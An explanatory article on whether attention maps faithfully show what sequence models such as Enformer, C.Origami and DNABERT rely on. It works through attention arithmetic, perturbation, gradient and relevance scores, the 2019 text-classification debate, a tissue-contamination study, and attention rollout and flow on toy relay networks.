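# When attention maps highlight the wrong regions: long-range dependencies and the evidence from computational biology

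## How an attention map becomes an explanation

Many neural networks that process long sequences, whether of words, DNA letters or amino acids, use attention. For each position in the sequence, an attention layer combines information from all positions, using attention weights to set how much of each one's information to include. The weights for each reading position add up to 1. An attention map shows these weights over the input, usually after some averaging. Biologists use such maps to explain predictions, assuming that regions with high weights mattered to the prediction. This assumption is disputed because the highlighted regions are not always the ones the prediction depends on.

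A typical attention map comes from Enformer, a network that predicts gene activity from DNA. *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) includes one for the human gene HNRNPA1. Enformer takes in 196,608 letters of DNA centred on the start of the gene and predicts, among other things, how active the gene is in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. Below the predicted activity, the figure shows the attention weights that the position at the start of the gene places on the rest of the sequence. At this gene and several others, the weights peaked both beside the gene and at stretches of DNA more than 20,000 letters away. Laboratory work had already shown that silencing some of the candidate stretches changes the activity of HNRNPA1. Avsec and colleagues took the example as a sign that Enformer uses biologically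 relevant regions.

A peak in such a map shows only that the weights were high there when the network computed its prediction. Testing the network can show whether different letters at that position would have changed the prediction, but only a cell experiment can show whether they would change the gene's activity in a living cell. Such an experiment existed for HNRNPA1, but readers are most tempted to rely on a map where nobody has run one.

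### Why distant DNA can affect a gene

A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, and its expression is the amount of RNA that results. Copying begins at the transcription start site. The promoter is the DNA immediately around that site, where the copying machinery assembles. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short patterns of DNA letters, or motifs, in the promoter. They also bind to enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase a gene's expression and can lie far from the gene.

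A chromosome folds inside the cell nucleus, and a loop can bring an enhancer up against a promoter tens of thousands of letters away along the DNA. Chromosomes also form domains within which contacts are frequent. *Cell-type-specific prediction of 3D chromatin organization enables high-throughput in silico genetic screening* (Tan, Shenker-Tauris and colleagues, 2023) describes how looping inside these domains restricts which enhancers can act on which promoters. A protein called CTCF sits at many domain boundaries and helps keep neighbouring domains apart.

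From high-confidence enhancer–gene pairs, Avsec and colleagues estimated that 47% of relevant enhancers lie within 20 kilobases (20,000 DNA letters) of the transcription start site and 84% within 100 kilobases. A network that reaches only 20 kilobases therefore misses about half of the relevant enhancers, which is why Enformer uses attention. The review *Deep learning approaches for noncoding variant prioritization in neurodegenerative diseases* mentions regulatory elements hundreds of kilobases from their gene.

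The HNRNPA1 example relies on CRISPRi, a laboratory method that silences a chosen stretch of DNA so that researchers can measure what happens to nearby genes. Avsec and colleagues used data from two CRISPRi studies that together suppressed more than 10,000 candidate enhancers in K562 cells. Such screens are the closest the field has to ground truth for checking long-range maps.

### The attention formula

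Inside the network, each position holds a list of numbers, its vector. An attention layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices and so produces three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how well the two match, and the value is the content that the second position passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the layer computes

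softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, so that every row of weights adds up to 1. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. Without it, as Farooq, Atito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transformer models in genomics*, large dot products would push the softmax into a range where its gradients are small and training suffers.

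A small example has three positions: the bin at a transcription start site, its neighbour, and a distant enhancer. Let the query at the start site be (1, 1, 1, 1). Let the keys be (1, −1, 0, 0) for the start site, (1, 1, 0, 0) for the neighbour and (1, 1, 1, 1) for the enhancer. The dot products are 0, 2 and 4. Since d is 4, we divide by √d = 2 and get 0, 1 and 2. Raising e to these powers gives 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which total 11.11, and dividing by the total gives attention weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Suppose the values are single numbers, 5 for the start site, 1 for the neighbour and 3 for the enhancer. The output is 0.090 × 5 + 0.245 × 1 + 0.665 × 3, or 2.69. An attention map of this layer, read at the start site, would show its tallest bar over the enhancer.

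Real networks repeat this operation many times. A layer contains several heads, each with its own three matrices and therefore its own attention weights, and another learned matrix combines their outputs. The network then stacks layers, so the second layer reads vectors that the first has already changed. A residual connection also adds each position's old vector to the output of the attention step. If the start site in the example held the number 1 beforehand, it holds 3.69 afterwards. The old vector is kept in full, whatever weight the position gives to itself, and the attention weights describe only the part that the attention step adds.

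Enformer also includes a term for relative position inside the softmax, so the weight between two positions depends on the distance and direction between them as well as on their contents. A position can therefore have a high weight partly because of where it is.

### Convolutions first, attention second

Attention compares every position with every other, so the number of weights grows with the square of the sequence length. A single head would have to compute almost 39 billion weights on Enformer's raw input. Long-range DNA models avoid this by compressing the sequence before applying attention.

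These models first shorten the sequence with convolutions. A convolutional filter slides along the DNA and scores how well each short stretch matches a pattern, and pooling then merges neighbouring positions. In Enformer, seven convolutional blocks reduce 196,608 letters to 1,536 bins of 128 letters each. Eleven transformer blocks, which contain the attention layers, then exchange information among the bins. With 1,536 bins, one attention head computes about 2.4 million weights. An output stage then produces 5,313 tracks for human DNA, each predicting a laboratory measurement in some cell type or tissue. Avsec and colleagues chose 128 letters because that is roughly the length of a regulatory element with several motifs, and because finer bins would have made the attention layers too demanding for their hardware.

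C.Origami, Tan and colleagues' network, compresses its input more. It predicts how often any two places within a 2,097,152-letter window of a chromosome touch. Its inputs are the DNA sequence and, for the cell type in question, measurements of where CTCF binds and which parts of the DNA are open to binding proteins. Convolutions reduce these inputs to 256 bins of 8,192 letters each, which then pass through eight attention layers.

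The compression limits the resolution of any attention map from these models. In Enformer, each attention weight applies to a bin of 128 letters, so it cannot identify a motif within the bin, let alone a single letter. The convolutions also take in letters from adjacent bins, so each bin's vector already contains some information about the surrounding sequence before attention is applied.

DNABERT (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier DNA model, has no such compression stage. It cuts the sequence into overlapping words of k letters, called k-mers. With k = 3, the sequence ATGGCT becomes ATG, TGG, GGC and GCT. Attention operates directly on the k-mers. The drawback is a short window of at most 512 tokens.

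### From many weights to one picture

Enformer has 11 attention layers with 8 heads each, so it produces 88 matrices of weights for one stretch of DNA. C.Origami produces 64 and DNABERT 144. That is too many to read, so researchers have to decide how to summarize them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology* that each head may learn a different kind of relation, which makes a biologically meaningful summary hard to extract. They add that researchers have dealt with this in quite different ways.

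Avsec and colleagues averaged all 88 attention matrices and took the row for the transcription start site. They scored each candidate enhancer by adding up the weights in a window of 2,000 letters around its centre. If the start site's attention were spread evenly over all 1,536 bins, each bin would get a weight of about 0.00065, and a window of 2,000 letters about 0.01. If one head in one layer put all its weight on a single bin and the other 87 put none there, the average for that bin would be about 0.011, roughly 17 times the even share. A moderate preference shared by many heads could produce the same peak, so the averaged map does not show which of the two occurred.

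Enformer computes one set of attention weights per input sequence, and all 5,313 tracks share it. The row drawn for HNRNPA1 in leukaemia cells would therefore be the same for the liver or the brain, even though the gene may depend on different enhancers there. Avsec and colleagues note this, and computed their other scores specifically for K562. C.Origami's weights can differ between cell types because its input includes measurements from the cell.

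Tan and colleagues averaged only the eight heads within each layer, which gives eight attention scores for every prediction. When they displayed the heads one by one, different heads concentrated on different regions. The layer-wise average highlighted places that shape the folding, such as domain boundaries, and it changed less than a gradient-based score when they shifted the window or retrained the network from another random start. But in their view neither score measured how much a given element influences the folding, so they built a separate deletion test for that.

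DNABERT's display stays closer to the raw attention weights. Ji and colleagues say the model allows direct visualisation of the importance of single nucleotides, and their tool for this, DNABERT-viz, shows attention weights over k-mers. One of their figures overlays the patterns of 12 heads on a sequence and marks two regions where the heads converge, both known protein binding sites. The k-mer weights still have to be converted into nucleotide scores. Ji and colleagues used k = 6 for their reported results, so a nucleotide away from the ends of the sequence belongs to six overlapping tokens, and its score has to combine six weights.

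Researchers can also average attention matrices over many sequences. To test whether Enformer had learned about domain boundaries, Avsec and colleagues averaged the matrices of 1,500 sequences centred on a boundary and compared them with those of 1,500 sequences not centred on any particular feature. The result describes a class of sites and reveals little about any one gene.

None of these procedures is wrong as a summary of the weights, but each requires the analyst to choose layers, heads, a row and a window width, and these choices can give a region a peak or remove it. Attention maps are attractive because the network already computes the weights when it makes a prediction, whereas other explanations need extra work. Farooq and colleagues say that attention-based explanations are intuitive and take little computation, but do not establish causality.

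### Three measures for comparison

An attention map is faithful if it agrees with what the prediction depends on. To test this, researchers compare the map with scores derived from the prediction. Three kinds of score are common in the literature.

**Perturbation tests** alter part of the input and measure the change in the prediction. When the alteration is a single DNA letter, the method is called in silico mutagenesis. *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes the full version, which changes every letter in turn to each of the other three and collects the results in a table with 4 rows and one column per letter. One Enformer input would require 589,824 altered sequences, so researchers often alter whole blocks instead. Avsec and colleagues replaced the 2,000 letters around an enhancer with random sequence and took the absolute difference between the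 predictions before and after (they also call this in silico mutagenesis, though it changes a whole block). In *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, researchers masked the distant parts of the Enformer input with N, the symbol for an unknown letter. Tan and colleagues deleted a segment, padded the end of the window, and averaged the absolute change over the whole predicted contact map.

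The small example above shows what such a test measures. Suppose that new letters at the enhancer change its key to (1, −1, 0, 0) and its value to 0. The weights become 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212, and the output falls from 2.69 to 1.64, a drop of 1.05. Before the change, the enhancer contributed 0.665 × 3, or 2.00. The drop is smaller than this because the weights must still add up to 1, so the share the enhancer loses goes to the other two positions. A perturbation score therefore includes the network's response to the change. It also depends on what replaces the old letters, and Wang and colleagues warn that it can underrate a feature that several parts of the network encode redundantly.

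**Gradient attribution** scores an input by how fast the prediction would change under a very small change in that input. The score is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the input, often multiplied by the input itself. DNA models encode a letter as four numbers, a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the rest, so gradient × input gives the derivative at the letter that is there. One backward pass through the network yields the scores for all letters. For the HNRNPA1 map, Avsec and colleagues computed these derivatives for the predicted activity in K562 at the start site. To score an enhancer, they summed the absolute values over the same window of 2,000 letters. In the small example, if we hold the weights fixed, the derivative with respect to the enhancer's value is its weight, 0.665, and multiplying by the value gives 2.00. The true gradient also includes the effect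 of the input on the queries and keys, since changing the letters changes the weights too. A gradient is a local slope, so it can be close to zero where the network's response has levelled off, even if removing the whole region would make a large difference. Two refinements, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, avoid this by comparing the input with a reference sequence, but according to Wang and colleagues there is no agreed way to choose the reference.

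**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from the prediction score and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If z_ij is the contribution of input i to unit j, and R_j is the relevance of unit j, then input i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

where the inner sum runs over all the inputs to unit j. In the basic scheme nothing is lost on the way, so the scores of all the input letters add up to the prediction. Applied to the small example with the weights held fixed, LRP divides the output of 2.69 into 0.45 for the start site, 0.24 for the neighbour and 2.00 for the enhancer. The method needs a rule for every type of layer, and for attention the choice of rule matters: one common variant treats the weights as constants and passes relevance only through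 the values, so that whatever determined the weights in the first place receives no credit.

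## What it means for a highlighted region to be irrelevant

A high attention weight on a stretch of DNA does not establish its model relevance or its biological relevance. Model relevance is how much altering the stretch in the input changes the prediction, and biological relevance is how much altering it in the cell changes the real outcome.

Attention, model relevance and biological relevance can disagree in any combination. Four combinations matter most for reading a map:

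| Attention on the region | Altering it changes the prediction | Altering it in the cell changes the outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | No | The map is wrong about the model and about the cell |
| High | No | Yes | The map is wrong about the model but marks a real enhancer |
| High | Yes | No | The map is right about the model, and the model is wrong about the cell |
| Low | Yes | Yes | The map misses a region that the model correctly uses |

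The failure studied here is high attention on a region that doesn't affect the model's prediction, regardless of what that region does in the cell. The opposite failure is low attention on a region that does affect the prediction. Both can occur at once, because attention on an irrelevant region leaves less for the others.

An unfaithful map is hardest to detect when it marks a real enhancer, because a comparison with known biology then seems to confirm it. Chen and colleagues define faithfulness as agreement with the model's own mechanism, but where explanation methods conflict, they recommend judging faithfulness by comparing each explanation with real data or expert knowledge. That comparison tests faithfulness only if the model has learned the relevant biology. If a network predicted a gene's activity from the promoter alone, a peak over a known enhancer would pass the check but misrepresent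 how the network made its prediction.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Researchers who study explanations of language models distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it acceptable, as when attention peaks over a known enhancer. It is faithful only if the highlighted factor is causally linked to the output. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) defines faithfulness counterfactually. A property A of the input x faithfully explains why the model's output f(x) is π if x has A and the output would not have been π had x lacked A.

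Most DNA networks output a number, so the definition needs a threshold for what counts as a different output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this threshold in the first of its two conditions, agreement, which requires the explanation's scores to predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions within a tolerance ξ. The second condition, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. If a long run of Ns replaces an enhancer, the sequence may be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change because the input is unfamiliar. A claim that a region is irrelevant to a model should therefore state the alteration and the tolerance.

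The choice of metric also matters. *HiLRP* (2026) compares 14 explanation methods on 10 image transformers. One common metric, Faithfulness Correlation, was indistinguishable from noise in every combination of model and method for which it is defined, so a low score on such a metric would not be evidence against a map.

### Tissue from the wrong organ

A study of contaminated pathology slides shows why attention to biologically meaningless material is not enough to establish the failure. Scraps of tissue from one patient sometimes end up on another patient's slide, and pathologists learn to ignore them. In *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023) tested how such scraps affect attention-based models, three trained on placenta slides and one on prostate biopsies. Each model cuts the slide image into small patches and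 turns each patch into a vector. An attention layer gives every patch a weight, and a classifier takes the weighted average of the vectors as input. The researchers added patches of foreign tissue to the slides without removing any of the patient's own.

In the prostate model, bladder tissue attracted attention and changed the diagnosis. Without bladder tissue, the model wrongly reported cancer in 20 of 314 cancer-free biopsies. Adding 10 bladder patches for every 100 prostate patches raised that number to 51 on average, and using equal amounts of both tissues raised it to 197. Irmakci and colleagues then picked the ten bladder patches with the highest attention and added only those to each biopsy, which raised the false positive rate to 97%.

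The map is faithful here because the bladder patches have high weights and their presence changes the diagnosis. The model is at fault, since bladder tissue is not evidence of whether this patient has prostate cancer. The bladder slide came from a low-grade tumour, so the classifier may have responded to tumour-like features in the wrong organ. The peak over a scrap of bladder serves the purpose of an explanation, because it gives a pathologist good reason to reject the diagnosis. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) likewise counts a wrong output as interpretable if its explanation is faithful.

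Umbilical cord is closer to an example of the failure. In the model that estimates gestational age from the placenta, cord was among the tissues with the highest attention, particularly when the researchers added only a little of it, but it did not significantly increase the model's errors. By comparison, adding bladder tissue at 30 patches per 100 raised the same model's mean error from 1.66 to 6.87 weeks. The cord result does not prove that the cord was irrelevant to the estimates, because the mean error can stay level while some estimates move towards the true age and others away from it. Proving that would require knowing how much each placenta's estimate changed.

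Irmakci and colleagues regard any significant attention to a contaminant as a critical failure, even where no error results, because it indicates that the model has not learned which tissue a disease belongs to. This judgement about biological relevance is a fair criticism of the models, but it treats the bladder and the cord alike when they call for different fixes. The bladder result calls for better training or cleaner slides, whereas if the cord really leaves the estimates unchanged, the explanation needs to be replaced.

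### Two enhancers that back each other up

Redundancy poses the opposite problem, because a perturbation test can show no effect for a region that the prediction uses. Suppose that a model predicts a gene's activity as min(1, a + b), where a and b each represent an enhancer and equal 1 if it is intact and 0 if it is deleted. The prediction is 1 with both enhancers intact, stays at 1 if either one is deleted, and falls to 0 only if both are. With both intact, the gradients with respect to a and b are also zero. If an attention map peaked over both enhancers, a researcher who deleted them one at a time would wrongly conclude that both regions were irrelevant.

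Naim and Asher's definition also wrongly classes each enhancer on its own as irrelevant, though it correctly classes the property "at least one of the two is intact" as relevant, because the prediction would have been different without it. Naim and Asher discuss a similar case in text, in which a film review contains several passages and attention to any one of them would be enough to classify it as favourable. They call this overdetermination and think it may be harmless in text classification. It is more of a problem in a search for enhancers, where the purpose is to learn which stretches of sequence the model uses.

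A stricter definition avoids the problem. Let x_S be the input after a researcher has altered a set S of other regions, and let x_{S+r} be the same input with region r altered too. Region r is irrelevant to the model if

|f(x_S) − f(x_{S+r})| ≤ ξ

for every choice of S, including the empty set. In the example, if S contains the second enhancer, altering the first takes the prediction from 1 to 0, so the first enhancer is relevant. A truly idle stretch makes no difference whatever else is missing.

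The drawback is that 20 other candidate regions form 1,048,576 sets, so researchers can test only some of them. Deleting one region at a time is still useful, but finding no effect is weak evidence that the region is irrelevant when other regions are likely to compensate for its loss. CRISPRi experiments that silence one stretch of DNA at a time have the same limitation.

### The 2019 dispute: do the weights match other measures?

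Most of the argument over attention as explanation goes back to three papers from 2019, all about text. Their main models were recurrent networks, which read words in order and carry a running state from each word to the next. The bidirectional kind reads in both directions, so the vector at each word can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier makes a prediction from the average. Each text has one row of attention weights, compared with the 88 matrices in Enformer.

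Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued from two premises: attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction should correlate with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. If a different set of weights produces the same prediction, they reasoned, it is an equally good explanation.

To test the first premise, "Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients and with the change in output when one word is left out. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For a bidirectional recurrent network on seven datasets for two-way text classification, the mean correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out scores. For a much simpler model that processes each word by itself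 before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was between 0.65 and 0.81 on the same datasets.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that many irrelevant words could add noise to the ranking and lower τ. But that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was still higher than either measure's agreement with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention agrees with the other measures on the few most important words.

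Their results also show that agreement between attention and gradients was no lower on longer texts. The two hospital datasets had by far the longest texts, averaging about 1,900 and 2,200 words, and correlations with gradients of 0.38 to 0.47. Film-review sentences averaged 19 words and had correlations of 0.38 to 0.40. However, the tasks differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, and a long text need not contain a long-range dependency. Jain and Wallace suggest, for example, that a few words are enough to identify a diabetes diagnosis.

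Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how earlier layers have processed the words. They used topic and review-rating datasets with five or ten classes. For each text, they set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the classifier again.

Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item, but the effect was often tiny. In a recurrent model with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers attributed this partly to redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. They still found the result surprising, because these models mostly weighed ten sentences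 or fewer.

Next they removed items one at a time until the predicted class changed, which a good ranking should achieve with few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In all 16 models whose vectors included context from other words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In ten of those models, it needed fewer removals on more than half of the test texts.

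The effect of removing attention depended markedly on how widely the earlier layers had spread information. The recurrent models' predictions often stayed the same until most of the attention was gone. Predictions changed sooner in models whose vectors took in only near neighbours, especially when attention ran over single words, and sooner still in models with no mixing. In the models with no mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. This pattern matches Jain and Wallace's contrast between recurrent and word-by-word models. Both results suggest that the problem arises before the attention layer. Both come from comparisons within a dataset, so they are stronger evidence than the comparison between long and short texts. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

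### The 2019 dispute: do other weights give other predictions?

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace kept each word's vector fixed and changed only the weights. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had one of the highest weights, and the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They found such weights for many texts, often close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. For the positive cases in the diabetes data, however, changing the weights did change the prediction.

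Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed this second experiment. They argued that a trained model computes its weights from the text, and that the weights and the other layers adapt to each other during training. Swapping in arbitrary weights, separately for each text, breaks that link. It also leaves so much freedom that matching the original output is unsurprising, since a review of 179 words has 179 weights to adjust and only one output number to match. They added that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

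They ran four tests, all on recurrent models doing two-way classification. In the first, they trained models with all attention weights fixed at the same value and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Replacing learned weights with equal ones lowered F1 from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset, from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other, and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset. They dropped the news datasets from further tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

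For the second test, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values and measured how much the attention weights varied. The weights were much the same across models on short film-review sentences, but varied a good deal on the negative diabetes cases. This makes the divergent weights that Jain and Wallace found on those cases less remarkable.

In the third test, they took the weights from a trained recurrent model and imposed them on a simple classifier that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes task, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.753 with the recurrent model's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. On film reviews, the three scores were 0.905, 0.888 and 0.863. The recurrent model evidently gives more weight to words that help predict the label.

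That result favours attention, but it doesn't show that attention is faithful. A word can be informative about the label even if the recurrent model's prediction doesn't depend on it, just as a peak can lie over a real enhancer that the network doesn't use. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the result as a model-independent measure of word importance.

In their fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter addressed their own objection to Jain and Wallace. They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible, so one set of parameters had to work for every text. They found such models. On film reviews, the second model scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. But the weights were harder to manipulate than the earlier experiment had implied, and the word-by-word classifier usually performed poorly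 with the second model's weights, with an F1 of 0.700 on film reviews. On the anaemia data, it performed as well with these weights as with the originals, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the skewed data and the few telltale words in positive cases.

The two sides' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative weights exist in some tasks, and cautioned anyone seeking one true, faithful interpretation in the weights. They defended attention as a source of plausible explanations. The correlation and erasure results are more relevant to the failure defined above than the dispute over alternative weights. Changing the weights while keeping the vectors fixed tests whether the output depends on the weights. If every vector contains the same signal, reshuffling the weights won't change the output, even if the output depends heavily on particular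 words in the input.

### What later work has settled

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both 2019 positions rest mainly on experiments. Theory has since confirmed that different attention weights can give the same output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accordingly describes attention as not uniquely identified by the output.

Naim and Asher tried to keep the weights meaningful by removing the part that has no effect on the output. They report that this makes the original weights and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial weights almost the same on the 2019 text datasets. Contrary to their claim, the cleaned weights can be negative, so they cannot always be read as shares. For example, if three positions have values 1, 0 and −1 and attention weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their procedure changes the weights to about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The output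 is still 0.97 and the weights still sum to 1.

Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied the failure more directly, using classification tasks in which the correct answer depends on only a small segment of the input, so there is a definite region that attention should highlight. Ordinary training sometimes produced models that were accurate but whose attention was uninterpretable. Training methods that favour sparse attention helped.

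The 2019 experiments largely left out transformers, the type of network that Enformer and DNABERT use. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) makes the related point that the debate relied largely on encoder models in classification tasks. Newer tests fill part of the gap. In *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026), researchers divided images into 196 patches and blanked them one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse. The faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, so a random order would score about 0. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, scored 0.27 on the ImageNet photographs, against 0.34 for LRP. On a second image set, the scores were 0.15 and 0.40. Attention rollout captured some information about what the model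 used, but less than LRP did.

Results for language models are similar. In *Contribution Weights* (2026), a score that also accounts for the vectors behind the weights identified critical words better than attention-based scores did, across several models and tasks. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares language models on the same inputs. The models' attention scores agreed strongly, but their scores from removing parts of the input did not, so two models can produce nearly the same attention map and depend on different words. The method of combining the weights also mattered, as scores from rollout were almost uncorrelated with scores from the mean or maximum weight.

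There is still a case for using attention. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) defends the weights as one part of an explanation when the aim is to reflect the model's architecture. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers must then test by disabling parts of the model (ablation).

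*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) provides the best evidence that attention weights contain usable information. Its method, AT2, treats each attention head's weights as a separate feature and learns how to combine them to predict the effect of removing parts of the input. The resulting scores were about as good as those of methods that need far more computation. The averaged map for HNRNPA1 instead counts all 88 matrices equally, whether or not their weights are related to the prediction.

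## How information moves before attention reads it

The 2019 experiments suggested that the problem arises in the layers before attention. An attention weight applies to the vector at a position, which may already hold information from other parts of the input when attention reads it. But an attention map shows the weight over the original letters or words at that position.

How far information moves depends on the kind of layer. A convolution mixes nearby positions, so it blurs a peak or shifts it slightly. A recurrent network can carry information the whole length of a text, one step at a time. An attention layer can move information between any two positions in a single step. Only the first of Enformer's eleven attention layers receives vectors that no attention layer has already changed, yet the averaged map for HNRNPA1 plots the weights of all eleven over the same DNA.

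If information moves from a distant enhancer to a position between it and the start site, and the start site then reads it there, the attention map will peak over that position. A relay position is one that passes on information from elsewhere while its own input contributes nothing.

### A relay in a two-layer network

A small network with two attention layers, each with one head, illustrates the process. A motif that raises the predicted activity sits at position 10 (the source), position 60 is the relay, and the network makes its prediction at position 90 (the read-out).

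Each position's vector has three entries. The first is 1 if the motif is present at that position and 0 otherwise, and the other two start at 0. Layer 1 reads the first entries and writes its result into the second. Layer 2's value projection reads only the second entries, and the layer writes its result into the third. The prediction is the third entry at the read-out. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the attention weights depend only on position, so changing the letters doesn't change them.

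In layer 1, the relay's attention weights are 0.9 on the source and 0.1 on itself. Its second entry becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. The read-out attends only to itself and contains no motif, so its second entry stays at 0. In layer 2, the read-out's weights are 0.9 on the relay and 0.1 on itself. Its third entry, the prediction, becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.81.

An attention map for this prediction averages the read-out's row over the two layers. The source gets 0 in both layers, so its average is 0. The relay gets 0 and 0.9, which average to 0.45, and the read-out gets 1 and 0.1, which average to 0.55.

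A perturbation test contradicts the attention map. Replacing the motif at position 10 lowers the prediction from 0.81 to 0, while replacing the letters at position 60 or 90 with any others that lack the motif leaves it at 0.81. The map therefore shows high attention on regions that don't affect the prediction and none on the only region that does.

Looking at the layers separately doesn't help identify the source. In layer 1, the read-out attends only to itself, and in layer 2 it attends mainly to the relay. The 0.9 weight from the relay to the source is in the relay's row of layer 1, which a map of the read-out's attention omits.

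### Following the path backwards

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both treat the network as a graph in which each position in one layer connects to the positions it attends to in the layer below. Both also allow for the residual connection, which keeps a position's old vector. If W is a layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, the adjusted matrix is

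A = 0.5W + 0.5I

so half of each position's weight goes to itself before the attention weights have any say.

Attention rollout multiplies the adjusted matrices of successive layers. A path's score is the product of the weights along it, and an input's total is the sum of the scores of all paths to it. In the example, the adjusted weight from the read-out to the relay in layer 2 is 0.45, and so is the weight from the relay to the source in layer 1. The source therefore gets 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.2025. The relay's adjusted weight on itself in layer 1 is 0.55, so it gets 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475. The read-out gets 0.55 × 1, or 0.55.

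Attention flow treats the same weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest link, and an algorithm finds the largest total flow from the read-out to each input. The path to the source has two links of 0.45, so it carries 0.45. The path to the relay's own input has links of 0.45 and 0.55, so it also carries 0.45.

| Position | Average attention | Rollout | Flow | Fall in the prediction when altered |
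|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (source) | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 60 (relay) | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 90 (read-out) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

Rollout and flow both improve on the average because they give the source a score above zero. But rollout still ranks the relay above the source, and flow does not distinguish between the two.

In this network, the error comes from the equal split between attention and the residual connection. Layer 2 uses only what layer 1 wrote, so the relay's old vector has no effect. Multiplying the original matrices without the identity gives 0.81 for the source, 0.09 for the relay and 0.10 for the read-out, which ranks the source first. If the residual share is r instead of one half, the source outranks the relay only when r is below 4/9, and outranks both the relay and the read-out only when r is below about 0.31.

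Dropping the residual share does not always fix the problem. A second network could have exactly the same attention weights, but with a layer 2 that reads the first entries, which record whether the position's own letters contain the motif. Its prediction would depend mostly on position 60 and not at all on position 10. Any method that uses only the attention weights, including average attention, rollout and flow, gives both networks the same scores, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

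### Rollout on real sentences

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the answer depends on "key". They added a special token to every sentence, and the model makes its prediction at that token. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then compared these changes with the special token's attention using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, like Kendall's τ.

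The unadjusted weights had a mean correlation of 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.10 in layers two to four, and 0.29 in the last layer. Mixing would produce this pattern, because only the first layer's weights apply to vectors that each contain information from a single word. Rollout and flow, both traced back from the last layer, reached correlations of 0.71 and 0.70.

The equal split can also lower the correlation. In the first layer, rollout differs from the original weights only in the added identity matrix, which raises the special token's weight on itself and leaves the order of all the other tokens unchanged. Even so, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.32.

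Neither method helped much on a larger language model that classifies film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with input gradients for 100 reviews, and no correlation exceeded 0.14 for any method in any layer they reported. They warn that both methods rest on many simplifying assumptions. In networks where a position can attend only to earlier ones, early tokens receive more attention simply because more positions can attend to them, and rollout and flow have the same bias.

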